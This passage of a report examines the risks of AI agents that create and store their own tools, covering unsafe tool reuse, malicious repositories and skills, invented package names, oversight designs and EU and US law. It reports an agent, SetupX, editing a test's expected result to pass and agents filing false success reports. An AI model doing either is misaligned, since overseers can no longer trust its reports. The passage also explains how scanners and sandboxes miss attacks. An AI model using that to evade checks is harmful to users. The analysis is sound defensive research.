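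These documents are good evidence that agents' written skills have reached commercial products, but much weaker evidence that agents in those products write and keep callable tools. Amazon's system makes callable tools, but Amazon built it for its own warehouses. One reason for the difference may be that a manager can review a page of instructions about refunds, while a new program needs an engineer to review it. Written skills are also easier to add to existing products because they don't need a new environment or any dependencies.

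### How much freedom deployed agents have

The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that most companies tightly limited their agents' autonomy in 2025. They collected 306 responses and analysed the 86 that concerned agents in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Turning a repository into a tool usually takes more steps than that, and ToolMaker needed an average of 21.8 actions.

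In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, as Amazon did with its procedure. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Others allowed their agents only to read data, or limited which systems the agents could reach.

The teams chose these limits mainly because they couldn't easily verify the agents' work. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and some would have needed months to collect and label the data for one. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check results and 52% used a model as a judge, often alongside a person. Coding agents' work was easier to check because developers could compile the program and run its tests.

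Upgrading to a newer model can break existing workflows, and one team ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. An upgrade could also break a tool library if the new model interprets a tool's documentation differently, so a company would need to retest its library after changing the model, even if no tool had changed.

Many of the survey's respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and the answers date from April to November 2025, before the current generation of models. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Agents may well have more freedom now, but teams limited them largely because they lacked good tests, which better models don't provide.

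### Uneven reliability inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI, which has access to some of the strongest models and plenty of people who know how to use them, announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

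OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines where coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
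| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

The improvement since March is large, but OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise even with the same agents if researchers had learned to choose suitable tasks, while the figures would understate the progress if researchers had begun assigning more ambitious ones.

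For production use, the gap between 79% and 25% matters more than either average. The same company's agents were about three times as likely to finish one kind of work unaided as another, so a company can't assume that an agent that succeeds at watching for problems can also write the software that serves its customers. It has to measure each kind of work, and each kind of tool, separately.

The work outside the 25% may still have been useful. A researcher may have corrected a small mistake or answered a question, after which the agent finished the job. But that help came from a person who was available and understood the task. An agent that writes a tool overnight and puts it straight into use wouldn't have that help.

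## Security risks of code that an agent installs, writes and keeps

A tool can give the right answer every time and still expose private data or let an attacker into the system. Tests of correctness miss this because they compare a tool's output with the expected result and ignore what else the tool does. Harm can enter in three ways:

- The agent installs outside code that someone has made malicious.
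- The agent writes a tool that has a security flaw.
- The agent reuses a sound tool in a situation where it isn't safe.

Reusing a tool can be unsafe even when the tool has no bugs and nobody is attacking the agent. Suppose an agent has to send a poster to everyone who signed up for a public event. It writes a tool called share_file, which uploads a file and returns a link that anyone can open. Weeks later, someone asks the agent to share a draft financial report with the company's board. The agent finds share_file in its library, sees that the description fits, and uploads the report. The tool works as intended, so anyone with the link can now read the report.

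### Reusing tools in riskier tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used a similar case to illustrate "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it changes itself. The paper's main experiment on stored tools used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive into a folder, then has to unpack another archive that may contain file names pointing outside the folder. A tool that trusts those names could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

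The agents could keep any tool they wrote for the first task and use it in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had acted safely. Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate (56%) and GPT-4o the highest (76%). The paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76%", which doesn't match these results.

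On average, the stored tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check. Even perfect inspection of every new tool would therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe outcomes.

A tool can become unsafe when the data change. In one of the researchers' extra examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in each patient's age and postal code, which can be enough to identify someone.

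The judge seems fairly reliable, since human experts checked its verdicts for two of the models and the agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 and 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the rates don't estimate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers designed the second tasks to expose security flaws. The agents' instructions also promised a reward for creating helpful tools and didn't mention security. The experiment also doesn't show that keeping tools caused the problem, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

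### The same test on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 11 newer models. Several people worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. Version 1.5 of their report, from February 2026, defines the rate of unsafe tool reuse as

rate = (1/25) Σ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the agent reuses its stored tool in the second task of pair i and the outcome is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.2 had 6 unsafe outcomes, which gives the lowest rate, 24%. Gemini 3 Pro had 14, which gives the highest, 56%. A single case changes the rate by 4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

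The average was 43%, well below the 65.5% in the earlier study by Shao and colleagues. Newer models may be safer, but the newer study's definition is also narrower. The earlier study counted any unsafe handling of the second task, including flaws in code that the agent wrote on the spot.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that the rate was zero for every model before the agents could keep tools. An agent with no stored tools can't reuse one, so this result follows from the definition and doesn't show that the agents' new code was safe.

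### Repositories with hidden malicious code

An agent that builds tools from other people's repositories can also package an attacker's code. To test this, Shao and colleagues used a model to hide malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, disguised as a normal part of each program. They kept 371 versions that could cause real harm. They then gave each one to six models as text and asked them to turn it into a tool.

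Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.28% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused in only one of the 371 cases. The instructions made the hidden code easier to miss, because they told the models to rely mainly on the README and use the code only for reference.

When the researchers told the models to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could apparently recognise much of the malicious code but didn't check for it unless told to. The refusal rate for Qwen2.5-72B, an older and smaller model, rose much less. These rates don't show how many harmless projects the models would reject under the same instruction.

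At first, the newer models in the framework report did only slightly better than the older ones, adopting 82% to 95% of the malicious repositories compared with 93% to almost 100%. Liu, Yu and colleagues then reminded ten of the models that stored tools and downloaded code might be unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes for six of them.

| Model | Unsafe tool reuse | With reminder | Malicious repository adopted | With reminder |
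|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 16 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 20 | 83.7 | 20.8 |
| Grok-4 | 48 | 32 | 94.4 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 52 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52 | 44 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

With the reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted almost none of the malicious repositories, but it reused tools unsafely as often as before. Perhaps a model told to be careful can find malicious code by reading it, but avoiding unsafe reuse requires noticing that a familiar tool no longer suits the situation. The reminder did little or nothing to stop Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B from adopting malicious repositories, so anyone who relies on one needs to test it on the model they use. All these models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently.

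Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the hidden code. A loop like ToolMaker's checks that the function works, and a project containing malicious code can still work correctly. The malicious code may also stay inactive until it receives a particular input.

### Package names that don't exist

An agent can also install malicious code by getting a package's name wrong. Package installers download from registries, public catalogues such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a name, the installation normally fails, which is harmless unless the agent then fabricates the package. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and upload malware under one of them, a technique security researchers call slopsquatting. The agent's next attempt to install that package will succeed and run the attacker's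 code.

At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the main peer-reviewed measurement of how often models mention packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8%, so the best open models may have caught up, but commercial models had hardly improved since 2024.

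All five models invented 104 names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries block some of them.

Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

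Churilov's list of names that all the models invented became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed online until November. In that time, one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, about 1% in each group. Publication had no visible effect on registration, but the groups were too small to detect a small or moderate effect.

These figures show that attackers have the opportunity and occasionally use it, but not how many people or agents installed the malware. The experiment also used models that couldn't look anything up. An agent that searches the registry may correct its own mistake, but when an agent installs packages automatically, nobody has a chance to notice a mistake.

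Checking whether a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) used a detector for invented package names to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names it flagged belonged to real but poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to stop a model from inventing names as it writes. Any method that treats the registry as a list of genuine packages will accept an attacker's package as soon as the attacker registers it.

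Users can also introduce false package names. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request mentioned a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, and 16 of 17 models gave instructions for using it. Another model falsely linked a different nonexistent package to Microsoft, which would make a reader less likely to check whether it exists.

### Malicious skills

Skills carry a similar risk because people share them through public catalogues, often without a security review. A skill's scripts usually run with all of the user's access, and its written instructions can direct the agent to do something harmful. One skill presented as a calculator contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

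Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They scanned every skill for suspicious patterns in its code and instructions, which left 4,287.
2. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and recorded what each skill did. This left 762 that behaved suspiciously.
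3. Two researchers examined the 762 by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

One actor had published over half of the 157, mostly by imitating known brands. The catalogues removed all of them after the researchers reported them.

The confirmed cases make up only 0.16% of the collection. This is a minimum, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an audit of 31,132 skills summarised in *SkillProbe* (2026), reports a much higher figure of 26.1%, but it counted skills with at least one vulnerability, and many of those are probably honest mistakes. The 0.16% is therefore a better guide to how likely a skill is to be an attack, and the 26.1% to how much careless code is in circulation.

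*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that a later scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces found 82 that hid an attack behind a useful function.

Marketplaces' own safety ratings may offer little protection. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined skills for software engineering. In one set of marketplace ratings, 81.9% of them were rated good for safety, 18.1% average and none poor, but a separate scanner found problems such as exposed passwords and overly broad permissions.

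### What common safeguards stop and miss

Software teams already use several safeguards against bad code:

- Isolation means running code in a container or virtual machine that has limited access to files and the network.
- Pinning means always installing one exact version of a package, ideally with a check that the file hasn't changed.
- An approved package list restricts the agent to packages that someone has chosen in advance.
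- Scanning means searching code or instructions for signs of danger, using fixed patterns or a model.

| Risk | Isolation | Pinned versions | Approved package list | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package name | Limits the damage | No help with the first installation | Blocks any name not on the list | Can miss new malware |
| Malicious code in a repository | Limits the damage | Stops later changes, but keeps what is already there | Covers the project's dependencies, but not its own code | Finds familiar patterns, but can miss disguised code |
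| Malicious skill | Limits what its scripts can reach | Stops later changes | Helps only if the list also covers skills | Can miss attacks split between several skills |
| Flawed tool the agent wrote | Limits the damage | No help | No help | Finds common flaws |
| Sound tool used on private data | Helps only if it blocks the data or the upload | No help | No help | Finds nothing wrong with the code |

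Isolation helps with the widest range of problems because it doesn't depend on recognising bad code. But a tool like share_file has to read files and connect to the internet, so a container that lets it share a poster may also let it share a financial report. The company would protect the report better by marking it as internal and blocking every tool from uploading it to a public link.

An approved list would block every invented package name unless someone had added one by mistake. It is harder to use with research software, which often needs obscure packages that aren't on any approved list. Pinning a package keeps its old security flaws in place until someone updates it.

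Scanners that only read a skill's files raise many false alarms. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the best of them had a precision of at most 1.1%, so about 99 of every 100 skills it flagged weren't confirmed as malicious. Checking what the skills did when they ran raised the precision to 99.6%. However, each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so an attack that waited longer could have escaped notice.

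A scanner also can't find attacks in files it doesn't read. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that reads a skill's written instructions and sends suspicious ones to a person, but the detector can't find an attack that exists only in the scripts. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), researchers have studied attacks in scripts less than attacks in instructions. A harmless-looking skill can also contain an instruction to download a malicious one, and a scanner that examines one skill at a time may miss the attack.

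Shao and colleagues propose checking tools twice. A scanner would examine each new tool before the agent stores it, and a model would decide before each reuse whether the tool is safe. They didn't test this. The second check is more interesting because a scanner would find nothing suspicious in the code of share_file. That check would have to work better than a reminder in the prompt, which didn't change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely.

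### Whether a tool library becomes steadily more dangerous

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tool library works like a ratchet, because its capacity for harm grows and the growth is effectively irreversible. An agent keeps tools that help it finish tasks, so a dangerous tool will stay in the library if it is useful. The agent will also tend to drop tools that check permissions, because they slow it down. Tools that are safe separately can also cause harm together. For example, a tool that reads files and one that sends email can together leak private documents.

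Shen and colleagues' agent deletes tools that it rarely uses or that often fail, and Amazon's engineers can restore earlier versions.

But this kind of automatic pruning judges tools by how useful they are. The share_file tool is popular and never fails, so it would be kept. So a narrower version of the claim is convincing: an agent that judges tools only by usefulness has no reason to remove one that is useful but unsafe.

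The evidence that libraries get worse over time is weaker. Lin and colleagues calculate that a system whose compliance with safety rules fell by 1% per round would lose about 40% of that compliance after 50 rounds (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). But they assume both the 1% rate and that nobody corrects the decline.

Lin and colleagues tested whether individual attacks could get into an agent's permanent store. They tried 40 attacks on two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-5. Hermes automatically turns its experience into executable skills and doesn't scan them by default. All 40 attacks produced a skill that Hermes saved. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval. Lin and colleagues counted these as blocked, although a user could still have approved them.

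When the same attacks reached Hermes through its ordinary installation route, which includes a scan, the scanner blocked only one of the 40. The paper's conclusion gives a different result, five out of eight, so it isn't clear how well the scanner works.

Lin and colleagues also argue that isolation, scanning and approved lists can't keep up with an agent that keeps changing its tools. They are right that isolation can't stop a harmful combination of tools if each one has permission to run. Their case against scanning is weaker. They cite the misevolution study for the claim that agents reject "externally flagged tools" in only 7% of cases, but nobody had flagged the repositories in that experiment. The figure is the best model's refusal rate without a scanner or warning, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a scanner's report.

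According to Lin and colleagues, neither OpenClaw nor Hermes could withdraw a learned capability or restore an earlier version of it. Developers could add both features. A harness could record which tool each task used, disable a tool as soon as someone finds it unsafe, and list the other tools that depend on it.

When the catalogues deleted the 157 malicious skills, they prevented new downloads but didn't remove copies that users had already installed. Similarly, a company can delete share_file from its agent's library but can't take back a financial report that outsiders have already downloaded.

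## The argument for oversight before deployment

Deleting a tool doesn't undo the harm it has already done, so a company may want rules about new tools before its agent starts work. The case for such rules has four premises:

1. A review at release examines an agent with known tools and permissions.
2. A tool-making agent changes its tools after the review.
3. Some of those changes affect safety.
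4. The agent's own checks don't reliably catch the unsafe ones.

If all four are true, the review doesn't cover the agent that people end up using, and someone has to decide in advance how new tools get into the library.

The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that rules written after something goes wrong would come too late. This is true of a leaked report or a mistake in a patient's treatment, but a company could reasonably wait for a problem before writing rules for a tool that sorts words. It also doesn't follow that a person has to review every tool, since a rule can require an automatic test instead.

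### How well the premises hold

Lin and colleagues support the claim that release reviews depend on a known set of tools. They contrast a static agent, whose interfaces a reviewer can list in full at deployment, with a self-changing agent, whose risks grow as it acquires tools. But a reviewer can also ask what the agent's permissions would let any future tool do. That review could establish, for example, that no future tool will reach the payroll records, but not that a future tool for reading medical scans will read them correctly.

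Lin and colleagues also argue that a self-changing agent gives defenders nothing fixed to rely on, because it can alter even the code that checks it. This argument applies to agents that can rewrite their own harness. ToolMaker's agents write functions but cannot change the program that runs and stores those functions. Reviewers can examine a harness that agents cannot change before release and build the rules for new tools into it.

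Paper2Agent locks its tools before anyone uses them, and at Amazon a person approves each rebuilt tool. Lin and colleagues define self-evolving agents as those that change without a person approving each step, which excludes systems like Amazon's. The argument for oversight therefore applies mainly to agents that add their own tools without human approval, like the Hermes assistant that saved all 40 of Lin and colleagues' attacks as skills.

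The argument for oversight requires only that some agent-made tools be dangerous. Few affect safety, and the most heavily used ones in the Yunjue library did general jobs such as searching the web. But *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, the paper that introduced ToolMaker, warns that people could misuse the automatic construction of biological and chemical tools to create "harmful agents or bioweapons". It also warns that fully automated research systems might accidentally produce dangerous compounds or protocols.

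The ToolMaker paper didn't measure either risk. An expert could install the same public software without ToolMaker, and the paper acknowledges that physical experiments still limit what automated research can do. But ToolMaker is meant for people who lack the skills to install research software, and some of them could have bad intentions. Testing tools for correctness doesn't prevent misuse, because a program that designs toxic molecules is more dangerous if it works.

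The false success reports on DeployBench and the faulty tools in EvolveTool-Bench are good evidence that agents' own checks miss wrong answers. This is only indirect evidence about safety, since a tool can be correct and still leak private data. The misevolution study provides more direct evidence, because its agents often used sound tools unsafely.

Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Ren and colleagues argue that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own changes falls into a "self-confirming loop". They recommend a separate checker that the agent can't freely modify. If the checker changes over time, it should only add tests, and people should be able to audit the additions. ToolMaker approves its own work and still got 12 of 15 tools right, so "loop" overstates the problem for a system like that. But in Matter's study, SetupX changed a test's expected result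 to get a pass, which it couldn't have done if it had been unable to edit the tests.

### An agent with a command line can already run anything

Many agents can type commands into a computer and run any program they write, so storing code as a tool gives them no new power. Such an agent could make a financial report public without share_file by writing the same upload code itself. A stored tool is also easier to inspect than code that exists for a few seconds. Amazon's engineers found a data error because a fixed tool kept failing in the same way. A ban on new tools could therefore make an agent harder to supervise.

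This objection doesn't apply to agents without a command line. Some of the companies Pan and colleagues interviewed only let their agents read data. An agent that can call approved functions but can't run its own code would gain a great deal of power if it could add functions to the approved list.

For agents that do have a command line, defenders of oversight can reply that a stored tool persists, so a mistake in it is repeated each time the tool is used. Suppose an agent's code for sharing a file has a 1% chance of making the file public by mistake. If the agent writes new code for each of 1,000 private files, it will expose about ten. If it writes one tool and uses it 1,000 times, there is a 99% chance that it exposes none and a 1% chance that it exposes them all. The average is ten either way, but the tool makes exposing every file far more likely.

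A stored tool also takes far less work to review. A reviewer can prevent all 1,000 leaks by reading one function, but would have to read 1,000 separate programs to prevent the ten leaks from fresh code. Persistence is therefore a good reason to review stored tools, but not to prefer fresh code.

Persistence matters more when someone attacks the agent. Lin and colleagues note that resetting a static agent removes the effects of an attack, whereas an attack stored as a tool survives into later sessions. This assumes that a reset clears everything except stored tools, but an agent with a permanent disk could leave a harmful program there without storing it as a tool.

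Another reply is that other agents may use the tool. Voyager's library helped AutoGPT, which hadn't written any of it. Suppose an events agent that handles only public posters writes share_file, and the company puts the tool in a library that its finance agent also uses. Someone reviewing the events agent would have had no reason to consider confidential reports. If the finance agent can call only the tools in the library, share_file lets it upload a confidential report, which it couldn't do before. If it has a command line, it could already upload one, and the library only makes that mistake easier.

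Finally, people can trust a tool too much because it has worked before. SetupX gives a repair a higher score if it has often worked, which is sensible as long as new problems resemble old ones. But a tool's record of outlining tumours correctly in 500 adults doesn't show that it works on children. People may also check a familiar tool less carefully. This is plausible, but the misevolution study and EvolveTool-Bench didn't measure it, so it is the least supported of the three replies.

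The objection holds against a rule that covers only stored tools. If an agent can run new code on patient records at any time, a strict approval process for its library leaves most of the risk in place. The limits on what the agent can access also have to apply to its one-off code.

### Whether limits on access are enough

If limits on access can contain any code, a company might not need to review tools at all. An agent without access to the payroll records can't leak them, however bad its tools are. These limits also work even if nobody spots a flaw in the code. They are probably enough for a tool that sorts words in a container with no network connection.

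Limits on access work less well when a tool needs that access to do its job, as share_file does. They also can't prevent wrong answers, since a tool can outline the wrong part of a scan while using only the scan it was supposed to read. A chemistry program could give a user a dangerous design without any network connection. Ren and colleagues recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code in a protected environment, but they still want each change checked before the system keeps it, to confirm that it works, stays within its permissions, and copes with random disturbances.

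### Whether people can keep up

Human review is only practical if agents don't make too many tools. The Yunjue agent had 97 tools after 2,500 questions. At half an hour per tool, a person could review them all in about 49 hours. In EvolveTool-Bench, agents that wrote tools without testing them kept 119 after only 264 tasks. At that rate, 2,500 tasks would produce about 1,100 tools and require 560 hours of review. The library was reset every 11 tasks, which probably led to duplicate tools, but the difference shows how much the review workload depends on the system's design.

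A company can reduce the work by merging duplicates and running automatic tests first, so that people review only the tools that pass. It can also deploy low-risk tools immediately and review them later. Ren and colleagues support this approach, noting that changes to tools are easy to reverse, unlike changes to a model's weights. But restoring an old version of a tool doesn't reverse a payment or a medical decision that someone made with the new one.

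Half an hour may also be too short. A reviewer can read a simple wrapper in that time, but checking the program underneath could take days. If reviewers start approving tools without reading them carefully, the company will have a record of approvals but little protection. The objection is therefore a good argument against reviewing every tool, but a much weaker one against reviewing the few whose mistakes would be serious.

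### Five arrangements for a clinical imaging tool

MedSAM is a published model that outlines structures in medical images. ToolMaker turned MedSAM's code repository into a working tool for $0.96, after six corrections, and the tool passed all six unit tests on three held-out calls. Suppose a hospital's agent builds a similar tool, and doctors want to use it to measure tumours before treatment.

Three successful calls are far too few for that purpose. ToolMaker's developers write that high-stakes uses such as clinical research need further validation and oversight from experts in the field.

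One possible fault is in the wrapper. A scan consists of parallel slices, and the tool calculates a tumour's volume from its area in each slice and the distance between slices. Suppose the agent saw only scans with slices 1 mm apart and wrote that distance into the code, but a new scanner takes slices 5 mm apart. The tool's outlines of the tumour would still look perfect, but the volume would be wrong. For a tumour that covers 6 cm² in each of ten slices, the tool would report 6 × 10 × 0.1 = 6 cm³ instead of 6 × 10 × 0.5 = 30 cm³.

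The hospital could handle new tools in five ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to the imaging tool | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed toolset | The agent can't add it, and engineers may include it in the next release | Doctors wait, or the agent writes unreviewed code for each scan |
| Automatic admission | It goes live after passing tests on labelled scans | The test scans may all have slices 1 mm apart |
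| Human promotion | A radiologist and an engineer approve a particular version | They may overlook the fault, and approval takes time |
| Tiered approval | Researchers can use it after tests, but use on patients needs human approval | Someone may put a risky use in the wrong tier |
| Audit records | The hospital logs each version, input and output | The first patients may suffer before anyone notices |

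A fixed toolset is the safest choice for a hospital that rarely needs new software, provided that the agent can't run its own code on patients' scans. But the hospital loses most of the benefit of an agent that makes tools. Automatic admission keeps that benefit, but it depends entirely on the test cases. If these include scans from every machine the hospital owns, they will catch the error in the volume, but they may miss it when the hospital buys another machine.

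When a person has to approve a tool before it goes into production, as at Amazon for its warehouse tools, that person can ask which scanners the tests covered. A radiologist is more likely to think of this than the agent or an engineer. The approval should apply only to one version of the tool and the conditions in which the hospital tested it, so that a new scanner triggers another review.

Tiered approval seems the best fit because the same code can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A hospital might use three tiers:

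- For research on anonymous scans, the tool needs only automatic tests and a container with no network connection.
- If a radiologist will check every outline and measurement, a radiologist and an engineer must first approve the tool on labelled scans that the agent has never seen.
- If the results go straight into another system, the hospital must also test the two systems together.

The harness should assign the tier based on who is calling the tool and what will happen to the result. If the agent chose the tier from the tool's description, it could repeat the mistake with share_file.

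Audit records are useful in all of these arrangements, though they can't replace approval. If someone discovers the error in the volume after a month, the log will show which patients had scans from the new machine. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) also suggests using such records to block the release of a new version if its tools do worse on held-out tests than the previous version's.

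### What the EU AI Act says about later changes

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, such as many medical devices, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The imaging tool would probably count as high-risk if doctors used it to plan treatment. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so the tool might fall outside the rules until the hospital started using it on patients.

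Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, in what the Act calls a conformity assessment. *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that assessment. CERRE explains that the change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *Article 43* then requires a new assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

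As an exception, systems that continue to learn after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

None of this wording mentions an agent that writes and stores a tool. On one reading, a better tool for an existing job changes how the agent carries out a function and could fall under the exception. If an assistant that the provider assessed for lung tumours wrote a tool for brain tumours, that would look more like a change of purpose. CERRE lists added tools and changes to an agent's harness among the changes that may alter a system's risks, which suggests regulators could apply the rules to new tools.

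A provider that wants to rely on the exception would need a detailed plan. CERRE says that later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan could specify the kinds of tools the agent may make, the tests they must pass and the accuracy they must reach. A statement that the agent may create any tool it needs would give an assessor nothing to check.

Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The first system's provider updates it under an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate. But the alarm system was set up for the old scores, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A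 tool that many other programs rely on could cause the same problem.

### Where the Act leaves gaps

The rules on substantial modification compare a system with the version its provider assessed. CERRE points out that general-purpose agents usually have no such version, because nobody released them as high-risk systems. A company that deliberately turns one into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Responsibility is much less clear if the agent starts doing high-risk work without anyone having decided that it should. In CERRE's view, the existing rule doesn't suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

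The law firm Arthur Cox reports that draft European Commission guidelines would extend the high-risk rules to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This could bring a general-purpose agent with an imaging tool under those rules. The guidelines cover whether a system is high-risk but not how anyone should approve its new tools.

CERRE identifies two further problems:

- A company that modifies a system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. The agent's developer might never learn that a hospital's copy has started measuring tumours.
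- Many small changes could add up to a large one without any of them requiring a new assessment. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic review of all the changes together, though it warns that this would add to companies' costs.

Periodic reviews would suit tool libraries well, because an agent may add dozens of minor tools that together let it do something new. But the agent could use a dangerous combination before the next review, so reviews would only limit how long the combination stays in use.

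The high-risk requirements also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If an agent released in 2027 starts making medical tools in 2029, whether the requirements apply could depend on whether a new tool counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

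### American laws and developers' own frameworks

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, and is mainly concerned with catastrophic harm. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. A hospital's imaging tool would probably not trigger a new report, because it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

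New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers of frontier models rather than on the hospitals and companies that use them. Neither law sets out a process for approving the tools that a customer's agent makes.

Developers' own safety frameworks can cover more, because they may apply to how a company offers a model as well as to the model itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to significant new features that made the company's earlier safety reports no longer applicable. The ability to create and keep tools could be such a feature, and OpenAI would then have to assess it before release, particularly if it might help someone build the biological or chemical tools that ToolMaker's developers warn about. But that would be a single assessment of the feature. The framework had no procedure for checking whether a particular hospital's tool measures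 tumours correctly, so the hospital would have to set its own rules for that.
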